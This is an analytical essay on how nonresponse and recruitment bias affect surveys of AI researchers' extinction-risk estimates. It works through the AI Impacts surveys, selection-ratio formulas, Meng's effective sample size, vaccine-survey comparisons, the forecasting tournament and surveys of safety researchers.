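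Most nonrespondents never opened the survey. They account for about 15,200 of the 18,459 working addresses, or 82%. Unless they had seen the questions elsewhere, they could not have objected to them as Dietterich did. They could only have reacted to the invitation, if they read it.

### Names, logos and links

The sender's identity could reveal the topic even when the invitation does not. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last two were known for their work on extinction risk from AI. According to AI Impacts, every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders raised the total to about 17%. Response rates varied more with the affiliations given in the text, but with no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially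 well, and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

Grace says this was not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the e-mail at the same time and concentrated on versions that seemed to work. She thinks she would have noticed if the logos of MIRI or AI Impacts had made a big difference.

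Even a careful experiment with this result would not have shown whether worried researchers were more likely to answer, because similar response rates do not mean that similar people responded. A MIRI logo might persuade 20 worried researchers to take part and put off 20 who think MIRI is alarmist. The response rate would stay the same, but the average respondent would be more worried. To detect this, the organisers would have to compare the answers under each logo, but AI Impacts reports only the response rates.

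The survey's history provides a better argument against this kind of self-selection. In 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5%. If the group's growing reputation had attracted worried researchers, that figure should have risen by 2023, but it did not. Two changes could have cancelled out, for example if the field became less worried while worried researchers became more likely to respond.

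Written comments also suggest that few respondents knew the organisers. In 2024, four people mentioned the name "Katja", and two of them said they were familiar with her. AI Impacts adds that recognition should be strongest among people who studied in the United States, yet those who studied in Asia gave higher numbers. Recognition therefore does not explain the regional difference, though it could still have had an effect within each region.

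### Researchers who had thought little about the subject

The strongest check uses a question in the 2023 survey about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). The 621 people who chose either answer had a median estimate of 5% for extinction, the same as the whole sample.

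As AI Impacts argues, the median would still be 5% if nobody with a strong interest in the subject had replied. Respondents without a strong interest are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were afraid of AI, and they probably knew less than others about AI Impacts and its earlier rounds.

The number of enthusiasts supports the same conclusion. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought and that it was a particular interest of theirs. This group should include almost everyone who works on AI safety, and some people who are interested but not worried. Even if everyone in the group gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents would have done so too, and the median without the group would still be at least 5%.

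The share of enthusiasts does not seem to have grown either. On a similar question about when such machines would arrive, 8% of respondents chose "a great deal" in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, and 7.6% did in 2023.

One table in the paper seems to contradict this, but it probably contains a mistake. Grace and colleagues report there that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. If that were right, it would matter a great deal how many of the first group had replied. But another table gives that group a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of its members gave more than 10%. The 71% is more likely to be wrong than the median, because only 38% of the whole sample gave 10% or more. If the 71% were right,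 almost nobody who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought could have done so.

The check is also limited because it covers only the median, which moves little when so many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The average is more sensitive to who responds. If people who had thought a lot about the subject, whose median was 9%, are overrepresented, the 16.2% average could be too high even though the 5% median is not.

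The check also cannot recover the answers of people who refused on principle. Dreyfus had thought about the limits of AI for decades, so if he had answered a question like this one, he would have been in the group that had thought a great deal, together with the people who fear extinction. Leaving that group out removes the worried enthusiasts without adding the sceptical experts who did not reply. People who have thought little about AI risk are a poor substitute for those experts, because their 5% may be a polite guess, while Dreyfus had firm reasons for rejecting the whole idea.

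### The critics' case and Grace's reply

Critics argue that each step of the survey favours people who take the risk of extinction seriously. The organisers belong to a community that worries about it, their earlier results are well known, and researchers such as Dietterich find the questions one-sided. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have an interest in risks from advanced AI, funded the 2023 survey. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not take part, critics think these influences could have had a large effect on the result.

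In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies to the point about funding. She says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. The group also spent about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce nonresponse bias, and she thinks it would be strange to do that while trying to create such a bias. This is a reasonable defence of the organisers' motives, but invited researchers who distrust the funders can still refuse to answer.

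She also denies that the response rate was low. A 2003 analysis, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys and suggested that about 10% was normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of life scientists on biosecurity had a response rate of 15.7%. So 15% is ordinary for a survey of this kind, but the bias could still be large.

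On the wording, AI Impacts points out that the survey covered far more than extinction. Half of the respondents saw questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before any mention of extinction, even as an example. This weakens the charge that the questionnaire was only about extinction, but not the objection from people like Dietterich, who had seen the questions and objected to how they approached the subject.

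Grace accepts that some people decline because of their opinions. She mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be about 10% of nonrespondents. She thinks this is too high, and says that even 10% would have only a small effect. Ten percent of the nonrespondents would be nearly 1,600 people, or 8.5% of everyone with a working address. If all of them would have given an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5% chance, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

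Applying the survey's results to the whole field assumes that the 14,000 or so researchers who didn't respond think like those who did. The checks make it unlikely that the 5% median depends on a small group of worried researchers who were eager to answer. They are much weaker evidence against a milder, more widespread bias, in which thousands of researchers who find the future of AI slightly boring are less likely to open the e-mail than those who find it slightly alarming. AI Impacts lists nonresponse bias among the survey's remaining weaknesses and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

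## How far can missing answers move a result?

The checks on the 2023 survey do not rule out a mild bias, in which researchers who worry about AI are somewhat more likely to respond than the rest. How far this would move a published figure depends on the selection ratio, which is the response rate of worried researchers divided by that of the rest.

In a hypothetical survey, 15% of the invited researchers respond, and 40% of the respondents give extinction at least a 10% chance. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had similar results, with a 15% response rate and between 38% and 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. From here on, a "concerned" researcher is one who would give at least a 10% chance if asked.

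### From the selection ratio to the true share

Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 researchers. Of the 150 who answer, 60 are concerned and 90 are not. The organisers want to know q, the share of all 1,000 who are concerned. If unconcerned researchers answer at a rate r, concerned ones answer at a rate k × r, where k is the selection ratio. Concerned respondents then make up q × k × r of everyone invited, and unconcerned respondents make up (1 − q) × r. The share that the organisers observe, s, is the first of these divided by the sum of both. The r cancels, which leaves

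s = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s = 0.4 and k = 3, q is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8), or 18%. The table gives the result for other ratios, with the response rates each implies.

| Selection ratio (k) | True share concerned (q) | Response rate of concerned researchers | Response rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
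| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 10.5% | 21% |

A ratio of 1.5 means that only about 6 or 7 more out of every 100 concerned researchers reply than out of every 100 others, a difference nobody running the survey would notice. For the true share of concerned researchers to be as low as 10%, they would have to be six times as likely to reply as the others.

The formula for q does not include the overall response rate. If the selection ratio is 1.5 and the observed share is 40%, the true share is 31% whether 15% or 60% of the invited researchers answered. A low response rate matters because it allows a larger selection ratio.

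### Christiano's argument about the ratio

In January 2024 a commenter called lilly replied to AI Impacts' announcement of the survey results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, asked how large this bias might be. Starting from the same 40% as above, he calculated that a ratio of 3 would reduce it to about 20%, slightly above the exact figure.

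Christiano considered a ratio of 3 implausibly large and said that even 2 would surprise him. The organisers had presented the survey as about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious reason why views on risk would so strongly affect who answered. He also mentioned the "piranha problem", a statistical argument that many large, independent influences on the same outcome can't easily coexist. By that argument, opinions about AI risk are unlikely to double a person's chance of answering, because many other opinions and habits should then have effects of similar size.

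He then looked for a measured ratio. The largest demographic gaps in the survey, such as the one between academia and industry, were ratios of about 1.5, and he took that as his starting guess for opinions too. The ratio could apply in either direction, so the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%" (the formula gives 31% and 50%).

Katja Grace asked where the critic got the idea that many AI researchers are not very concerned, and why its source was less biased than the survey. The idea came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues. The critic replied that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about nonresponse bias, and that at 15% nobody can rule it out. Respondents were probably younger and lower paid than nonrespondents, and more likely to know about the earlier AI Impacts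 surveys.

The critic never suggested a ratio, so the reply does not show that Christiano's was too low. But Christiano's case for 1.5 is weak. He said he had seen no research that would help estimate the effect, and he based his number on traits such as employer, which are not directly related to the survey's subject. People's opinions about AI could affect whether they take a survey about AI more than their employer does.

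The experiments by Groves, Presser and Dipko on topic interest offer a better starting point. At a response rate of 15%, their result corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3, so an observed 40% would mean a true figure of 34%. Because the experiments measured the effect of interest rather than concern, the ratio for concern would be smaller if many interested researchers are unworried, or larger if extinction provokes stronger feelings than survey topics such as schools or babies.

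### Assuming nothing about nonrespondents

We can calculate how wrong the 40% could be without guessing the ratio. In the survey of 1,000 researchers, 60 of the 150 respondents are concerned. The true share is 6% (60 out of 1,000) if none of the 850 nonrespondents are concerned, and 91% (910 out of 1,000) if all of them are.

These worst-case bounds are 85 points apart because 85% of the researchers did not answer. Inviting more people would not narrow the gap. With 100,000 invitations and the same response rate, the bounds would still be 6% and 91%.

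The bounds are wide because they allow for response patterns that hardly anyone would expect. The true share could be 6% only if every concerned researcher answered, including those who were on holiday or whose invitation went to spam, while fewer than 10% of the others did, a selection ratio of more than 10. It could be 91% only if every unconcerned researcher answered and just 7% of the concerned ones did.

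A limit on the selection ratio narrows the range a great deal. If neither group was more than three times as likely to answer as the other, the true share lies between 18% and 67%. A limit of 2 gives 25% to 57%, and Christiano's 1.5 gives 31% to 50%. An assumption about direction alone helps less. Assuming only that concerned researchers were at least as likely to answer as the others puts the true share between 6% and 40%.

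All of these ranges depend on a judgement about the people who did not answer. The survey data cannot provide a basis for that judgement, but following up with some of the nonrespondents could.

### A correlation and an effective sample size

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, described the same problem in terms of a correlation. Give each invited researcher a 1 if she answered and a 0 if she didn't, and a second 1 or 0 for whether she is concerned. The correlation between the two sets of numbers, ρ, is zero if concerned and unconcerned people answered equally often. Meng showed that the error in a survey's result is always the product of three terms:

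error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In this equation, f is the share of people who answered, and σ is the standard deviation of what is being measured, which reflects how much people differ. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any survey in which people report their views truthfully.

With a ratio of 1.5, the true share is 31% and the observed 40% is 9.2 points too high. The second term is √(0.85 / 0.15), or 2.38, and σ is 0.46. So ρ must be about 0.08, which most social scientists would call a very weak correlation.

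Meng also worked out how many people a perfect random sample, in which everyone answers, would need in order to be about as accurate. He called this the effective sample size, and for a large population it is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the example, this gives an effective sample of 25 people. A random sample of 25 would typically miss the true share by about 9 points, the same as the survey's bias. The effective sample would be 25 whether the survey had 150 respondents or the 2,704 who answered the question about long-run outcomes in 2023. With 2,704 respondents, the usual margin of error around 40% would be less than 2 points, so the published range would not include the true share.

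Even a ratio of 1.1, which few people would worry about, reduces the effective sample to about 460 people. A ratio of 2 reduces it to 8 people, and a ratio of 3 to 3 people.

Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey of voters, the correlation between reporting a preference and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, because his supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. He calculated that even with a correlation this small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. In a survey of AI authors answered by 15% of the population, the same correlation would move a result of 40% by only about 0.6 points.

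Nobody can calculate ρ from a survey's own data, since everyone in the data answered. Meng could calculate it because the election results later showed how people had voted, and he suggested using such results to estimate the likely error in similar surveys. Nobody has checked a survey about extinction from AI in this way, so the 0.08 here comes entirely from assuming a ratio of 1.5.

An effective sample of 25 corresponds to an error of 9 points here, which still leaves the survey useful for some questions. Whether the figure is 31% or 40%, concern about extinction is not confined to a tiny fringe of AI researchers. But an error of that size could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether concern has risen by 5 points since the last survey.

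### Medians, averages and shares

The same missing people can affect a median, an average and a share above a threshold very differently. The 2023 question about long-run outcomes is a good example because Grace and colleagues published several points of the distribution of answers. They report that 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and that one in ten gave it at least 25%.

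Here are two ways concerned people might be overrepresented. In the first, everyone who would give at least 5% is 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone who would give less. In the second, the most worried tenth of respondents are three times as likely to answer as everyone else. For the second case, we also have to assume how high that tenth's answers were, and the table uses an average of 45%.

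| Figure | Published | Broad, mild selection (ratio 1.5) | Narrow, strong selection (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Below 5% | 5% |
| Average | 9% | About 7.4% to 8.3% | About 6.4% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% | 31% | 34% |

Narrow selection leaves the median at 5%, but the average falls by almost a third. Many critics have this bias in mind when they imagine that AI safety enthusiasts are especially eager to take the survey, and the median is a good defence against it.

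Broad selection has the opposite pattern. The average falls only a little, but the median drops below 5% once the ratio passes about 1.37, so Christiano's guess of 1.5 would be enough. The 5% median is therefore less secure than its stability across years and questions suggests. It has stayed at 5% partly because so many people choose that number that the shares above and below it can change considerably before the median moves.

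The result would change little in substance if researchers who give an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance were 1.5 times as likely to answer as those who give it less. Their true share would be about 48% instead of 57.8%. The median would fall below 5%, but it would still be right to say that roughly half of researchers give at least a 5% chance. In the other direction, the median would rise to 10% if people below 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as people at or above it.

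The share above a threshold is the easiest figure to correct, because the formula for q applies to it directly. It changes smoothly with the ratio, while the median can jump suddenly, and a few extreme answers cannot distort it the way they can distort an average. If organisers published the full distribution, readers could make this correction at any threshold.

### Surveys that researchers could check

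When researchers have reliable information about the people who did not answer, they can check whether ratios of 1.5 or 2 occur in practice.

Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 meta-analysis drew on studies that had such information and found little correlation between response rates and bias. The formula for q helps explain this, because a survey with a ratio of 1.5 is equally far off whether its response rate is high or low.

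Later studies disagree about whether response rates matter. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and found that bias did not rise as response rates fell. But they measured bias using respondents' sex, so their study does not show whether people with particular opinions became harder to reach. They also cite Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that surveys with higher response rates tended to have less bias.

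COVID-19 vaccination provided an unusually clear test of survey accuracy because the US government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys of American adults.

| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Share of invited people who took part | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
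|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points |

In April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size for this question was below 10. A similar survey in India had about 25,000 respondents a week and an effective sample size of 2, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

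If between 50% and 60% of American adults had received a first dose by mid-May, the errors in the two large surveys correspond to selection ratios of about 1.8 to 2.2. Neither survey said when recruiting that it wanted to hear from vaccinated people. This calculation attributes the whole error to selection, although some of it may have other causes, such as people misreporting their vaccination or being unreachable online. Even so, this is the kind of evidence Christiano asked for, and it makes a ratio of 2 harder to dismiss.

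The comparison with AI researchers is loose. Education, political views and internet access all affect whether Americans get vaccinated, and they may also affect whether Americans answer surveys. Concern about AI may be less closely linked to what makes a researcher open an e-mail. AI researchers also resemble one another more than American adults do, at least in education, and a larger share of them took part than in either of the large surveys.

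Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey did not adjust for education or race, which explains some of its error. But the Household Pulse adjusted for both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May.

The errors also grew from only a few points in January 2021, so both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues note that this could happen even if the same kinds of people kept answering. As vaccines became widely available, vaccination depended more on personal choice and less on eligibility, so it may have become more closely related to the habits that make people answer surveys. Christiano had argued that nonresponse interferes less with tracking changes in a community's views. That is true if the bias stays constant, but in a survey about AI it could change as the subject becomes better known or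 more political, even if the organisers send the same e-mail every year.

The team that ran the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. Deciding where to send resources depends more on differences between places than on the national level, and for that purpose they put the survey's effective sample size in the thousands or tens of thousands a week. By the same reasoning, the AI Impacts surveys may be better for ranking researchers' worries, such as misinformation above some other danger, than for estimating how many worry about extinction, provided that selection affects the answers being compared in a similar way.

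A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. The Axios-Ipsos poll did better because its organisers recruited panel members by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Its 50% participation rate is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 15% because it counts only people who had already joined the panel.

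### Is 15% too low?

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that leading medical journals expect survey response rates above 60% (JAMA) or 65% (the BMJ). By that standard, the AI Impacts result should not have been published in anything like its present form.

The rule has a sound basis, because a high response rate limits how large the selection ratio can be. If 60% of invited researchers answer and 40% of those who answer are concerned, the ratio cannot be 3, because more than 100% of the concerned researchers would have had to answer.

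| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share | Largest possible selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 91% | 10.4 |
| 60% | 24% | 64% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 28% | 58% | 1.7 |

But the possible error doesn't drop suddenly at a response rate of 60% or 70%. In a survey with a 70% response rate, an observed share of 40% could still be up to 12 points too high or 18 points too low. Anyone who rejects a survey with a 15% response rate because bias "cannot be ruled out" would also have to reject this one, if an error of 12 points mattered. Belgium's health survey, which clearly underestimated poor health, would have met JAMA's threshold.

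A fixed response-rate threshold can also encourage organisers to pursue the people who are easiest to persuade to respond. If those people are mostly concerned about AI risk, the response rate would rise but the result would become less accurate. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, called nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error and discussed other ways to judge whether respondents are representative.

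With a 15% response rate, the survey's own data therefore cannot exclude a large error in the 40% figure, though the low rate does not show that the figure is wrong or in which direction it is likely to be wrong. The case for trusting it has to rest on other evidence: how vaguely the organisers described the topic, what they know about nonrespondents, and how much selection affected other surveys. The vaccination surveys suggest allowing for a ratio of up to about 2 in the direction that critics fear, and Christiano's guess allows for 1.5 in the other. On those assumptions, the true share is between 25% and 50% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach. Reducing it to 10% would take a ratio of 6, and none of the surveys of American adults came close to that.

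## What does recruitment through forecasting and AI safety networks do to the answers?

AI Impacts chose whom to invite before knowing what they thought about AI, so their opinions could affect who took part only through their decisions about whether to answer. Other organisers recruit through personal invitations, fellowships, mailing lists, online forums and referrals from existing participants. In those surveys, a researcher's opinions can also affect whether she hears about the survey.

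Many of these participants come from three overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of them give priority to preventing human extinction. The rationalist community grew up around blogs about clear thinking, such as LessWrong, and has long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions about elections, prices and other world events in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

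Referrals can distort a sample quickly. Suppose 10% of the researchers in a field are concerned about AI risk, but 60% of a concerned researcher's professional contacts are concerned. An organiser who asks a few concerned friends to forward an invitation will reach a group in which 60% are concerned, six times the true share. If those people forward it to their own contacts, the share among the new recipients falls to about 38%, assuming that everyone has the same number of contacts. A survey that relies on one or two rounds of forwarding therefore over-represents the views of whoever started it. The organiser also cannot calculate a true response rate, because nobody can count how many people saw a forwarded e-mail.

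### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 people to estimate the chances of disasters and try to persuade one another. It counted 89 as experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and 80 as superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said.

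Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the recruitment in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers approached people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and asked their professional networks to forward the invitation. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

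The organisers also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply. The advertisement quoted William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, calling participation "a very high-impact activity". His endorsement gives people who share his priorities a much stronger reason to apply than it gives machine learning professors who have never heard of him.

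Participants also had to give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, in return for $2,000 to $10,000. At the lowest payment and the minimum hours, that is about $42 to $56 an hour, which would not attract many senior researchers at AI companies. The AI Impacts questionnaire, by comparison, takes about 15 minutes. A busy scientist with no particular interest in extinction might fill it in for $50, but would be much less likely to spend months debating the subject.

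According to the full report, quoted in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample and says the experts were perhaps younger than people usually described as experts.

The table shows the median forecasts. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that particular danger. Extinction from AI included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

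| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Human extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

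These small probabilities are rough, partly because members of the public gave far lower answers when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. But an eightfold gap between two groups answering the same question about AI is hard to explain as noise.

### Did ties to effective altruism raise the experts' figure?

The headline results divide participants by expertise but not by ties to effective altruism, so they do not show whether experts with such ties gave higher numbers. The effect could be large. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 3%. Suppose that 42% of them had attended a meetup, the same share as among all the experts, and that every attendee gave an estimate above 3%. The median for the other AI experts would then be at the 29th percentile of all the AI experts' estimates, which could be far below the 3% expected if the ties made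 no difference.

The forecasts about nuclear war are some evidence that these ties are not the whole explanation. Effective altruists often consider nuclear war a much smaller threat to humanity's survival than AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over about a century. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55%. They too gave a higher estimate than the superforecasters, by a factor of more than seven. People who choose to study a danger may tend to think it larger than others do, whichever movement they belong to, which would still make them unrepresentative of scientists in general.

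Dropout could also have changed the mix of participants. According to the comments under the announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks this was a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall forecasts, because those who stayed hardly changed theirs. The 21 AI experts who answered a questionnaire after the tournament had given AI extinction a median of 2% during it, against 3% for all the AI experts, so those who remained involved were, if anything, slightly less worried. But the median was also lower among the superforecasters who answered (0.225%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters), even though there were 78 of them, so neither difference is strong evidence.

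One commenter suggested that signing up was a stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecast as a hobby. The experts who accepted may therefore have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. This is plausible, and such openness would raise the experts' average risk estimate even if none of them had any connection with effective altruism. The organisers could have tested this explanation by giving everyone a personality questionnaire.

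### Forecasting specialists may be biased the other way

Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy on questions about the next year or two, such as who will win an election. Assuming that dramatic changes will not happen usually makes such forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters may carry this habit over to AI and give extinction too low a probability. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

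They also form a network of their own. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk, which could mean that the better forecasters were less worried. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The institute's staff point out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Eighty people who have learned from each other give less independent evidence than 80 strangers would. (The group's boundaries were also a little loose. One participant wrote afterwards that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they were not one.)

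Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments. The final figures therefore depended almost entirely on participants' initial opinions, and so on whom the organisers had admitted.

In a smaller study in the spring of 2023, the institute deliberately recruited people for their views because it wanted to understand the disagreement. It chose 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters who had given low forecasts in the tournament, and 11 concerned people. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism recommended the concerned group. The sceptics' initial median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. The midpoint of these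 medians is about 12.5%, but the organisers could have moved a combined estimate almost anywhere between them by changing how many people they recruited from each side. The design is sensible for studying why people disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how many people hold each view.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same experts and can therefore show whether they change their minds. The 2022 tournament could not, because it closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, any slant in the panel's original membership carries into every later round, so an estimate of catastrophic risk that stays the same for years would not show that the members are typical.

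### The MIT panel of 272 experts

The Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited people for their knowledge of AI risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes them as AI risk assessment specialists from 37 countries who work in industry, universities, government and civil society. They answered three rounds of questions in late 2025.

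The panel gave 18 of 24 categories of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks, at 21.5%. The panel put all 24 categories above 5% even with practical safeguards.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined "catastrophe" broadly, to include, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. Someone who thinks AI has no chance of killing everyone could reasonably expect it to cause losses of that size by 2030. The categories also overlap, so adding the 24 figures together would count some outcomes more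 than once.

People who specialise in assessing AI risk have usually decided already that the risks deserve attention. This probably makes the panel more worried than AI researchers in general, though not necessarily about extinction. Its members gave high figures for inequality, environmental harm and false information as well as for rogue systems, and some of them may think that talk of extinction distracts from these other problems. The study therefore has a different slant from a survey of effective altruists, even if both produce high figures.

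Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%. The interval reflects how much the experts' answers varied, but not the possibility that experts with other views were never asked, declined, or left between rounds. Readers also can't work out how many experts refused from the count of 272 participants without knowing how many were invited. The paper names many of the experts as authors, so unlike most survey respondents they had a public connection with the result.

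The paper also shows how easily writers can blur whose estimate they are citing. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament saw roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

Some organisers have surveyed AI safety researchers directly. Their response rates were well above the 15% that AI Impacts got in 2023.

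In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organisations to pass the survey on. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on threats to humanity, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

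| Survey | Asked | Answered | Response rate | What people estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 135 | 75 | 56% | How likely each of five scenarios was, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe | 10% to 12.5% for each |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | 38% | Chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |
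| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | – | 59 published | – | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The survey with the highest response rate, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, did not measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. It asked them to assume that one had happened and to say what kind it was likely to have been. Someone who thinks the overall chance is one in a million could give the same answers as someone who thinks it is 90%. The safety researchers disagreed widely about the scenarios, and every scenario was given a probability of 70% or more by at least one respondent.

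Bensinger's question is broader than extinction, because a future could be pleasant and still be drastically worse than the best one available. Answers ranged from about 2% to over 95%. He could also make a small check for nonresponse bias. MIRI, whose staff tend to be particularly pessimistic, accounted for about 15% of the people he invited and 19% (5 of 27) of the respondents who named an employer. One fewer MIRI respondent would have removed the difference.

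Even someone inside the network can misjudge its views. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of losing most of the future's value through unsolved safety problems. When he later asked a similar question, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) put the chance above 10%. So these surveys are a useful guide to what safety researchers think, even for other safety researchers.

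Answers from safety researchers cannot replace a survey of scientists, however many of them reply. Suppose a country has 20,000 AI researchers, and a survey asks only the 200 who work on safety. All 200 answer, and their average is 34%, the same as at the 2026 summit. If their average had been 44% instead, the average for all 20,000 researchers would have been only 0.1 points higher, because it depends almost entirely on the other 19,800.

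Safety researchers are also unlike a random group of 200, because their opinions about the risk helped determine whether they joined the group. People seldom devote their careers to a danger they don't believe exists. Attending the summit involved further selection. One critic said the organisers had partly invited people who already agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the attendees were a selected group, but thought many had probably answered before reading the essays.

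The lowest of the 59 published answers was 5%, which is the median among AI authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. (The summit question covered extinction from any cause, so the two are not quite comparable.) The bias therefore cannot be corrected from the data. The formula for the true share of concerned people, s / (s + k(1 − s)), works by giving more weight to unconcerned respondents, and if "concerned" means giving at least 5%, the summit sample has none. In that case s is 1, and the formula gives 100% for every selection ratio k.

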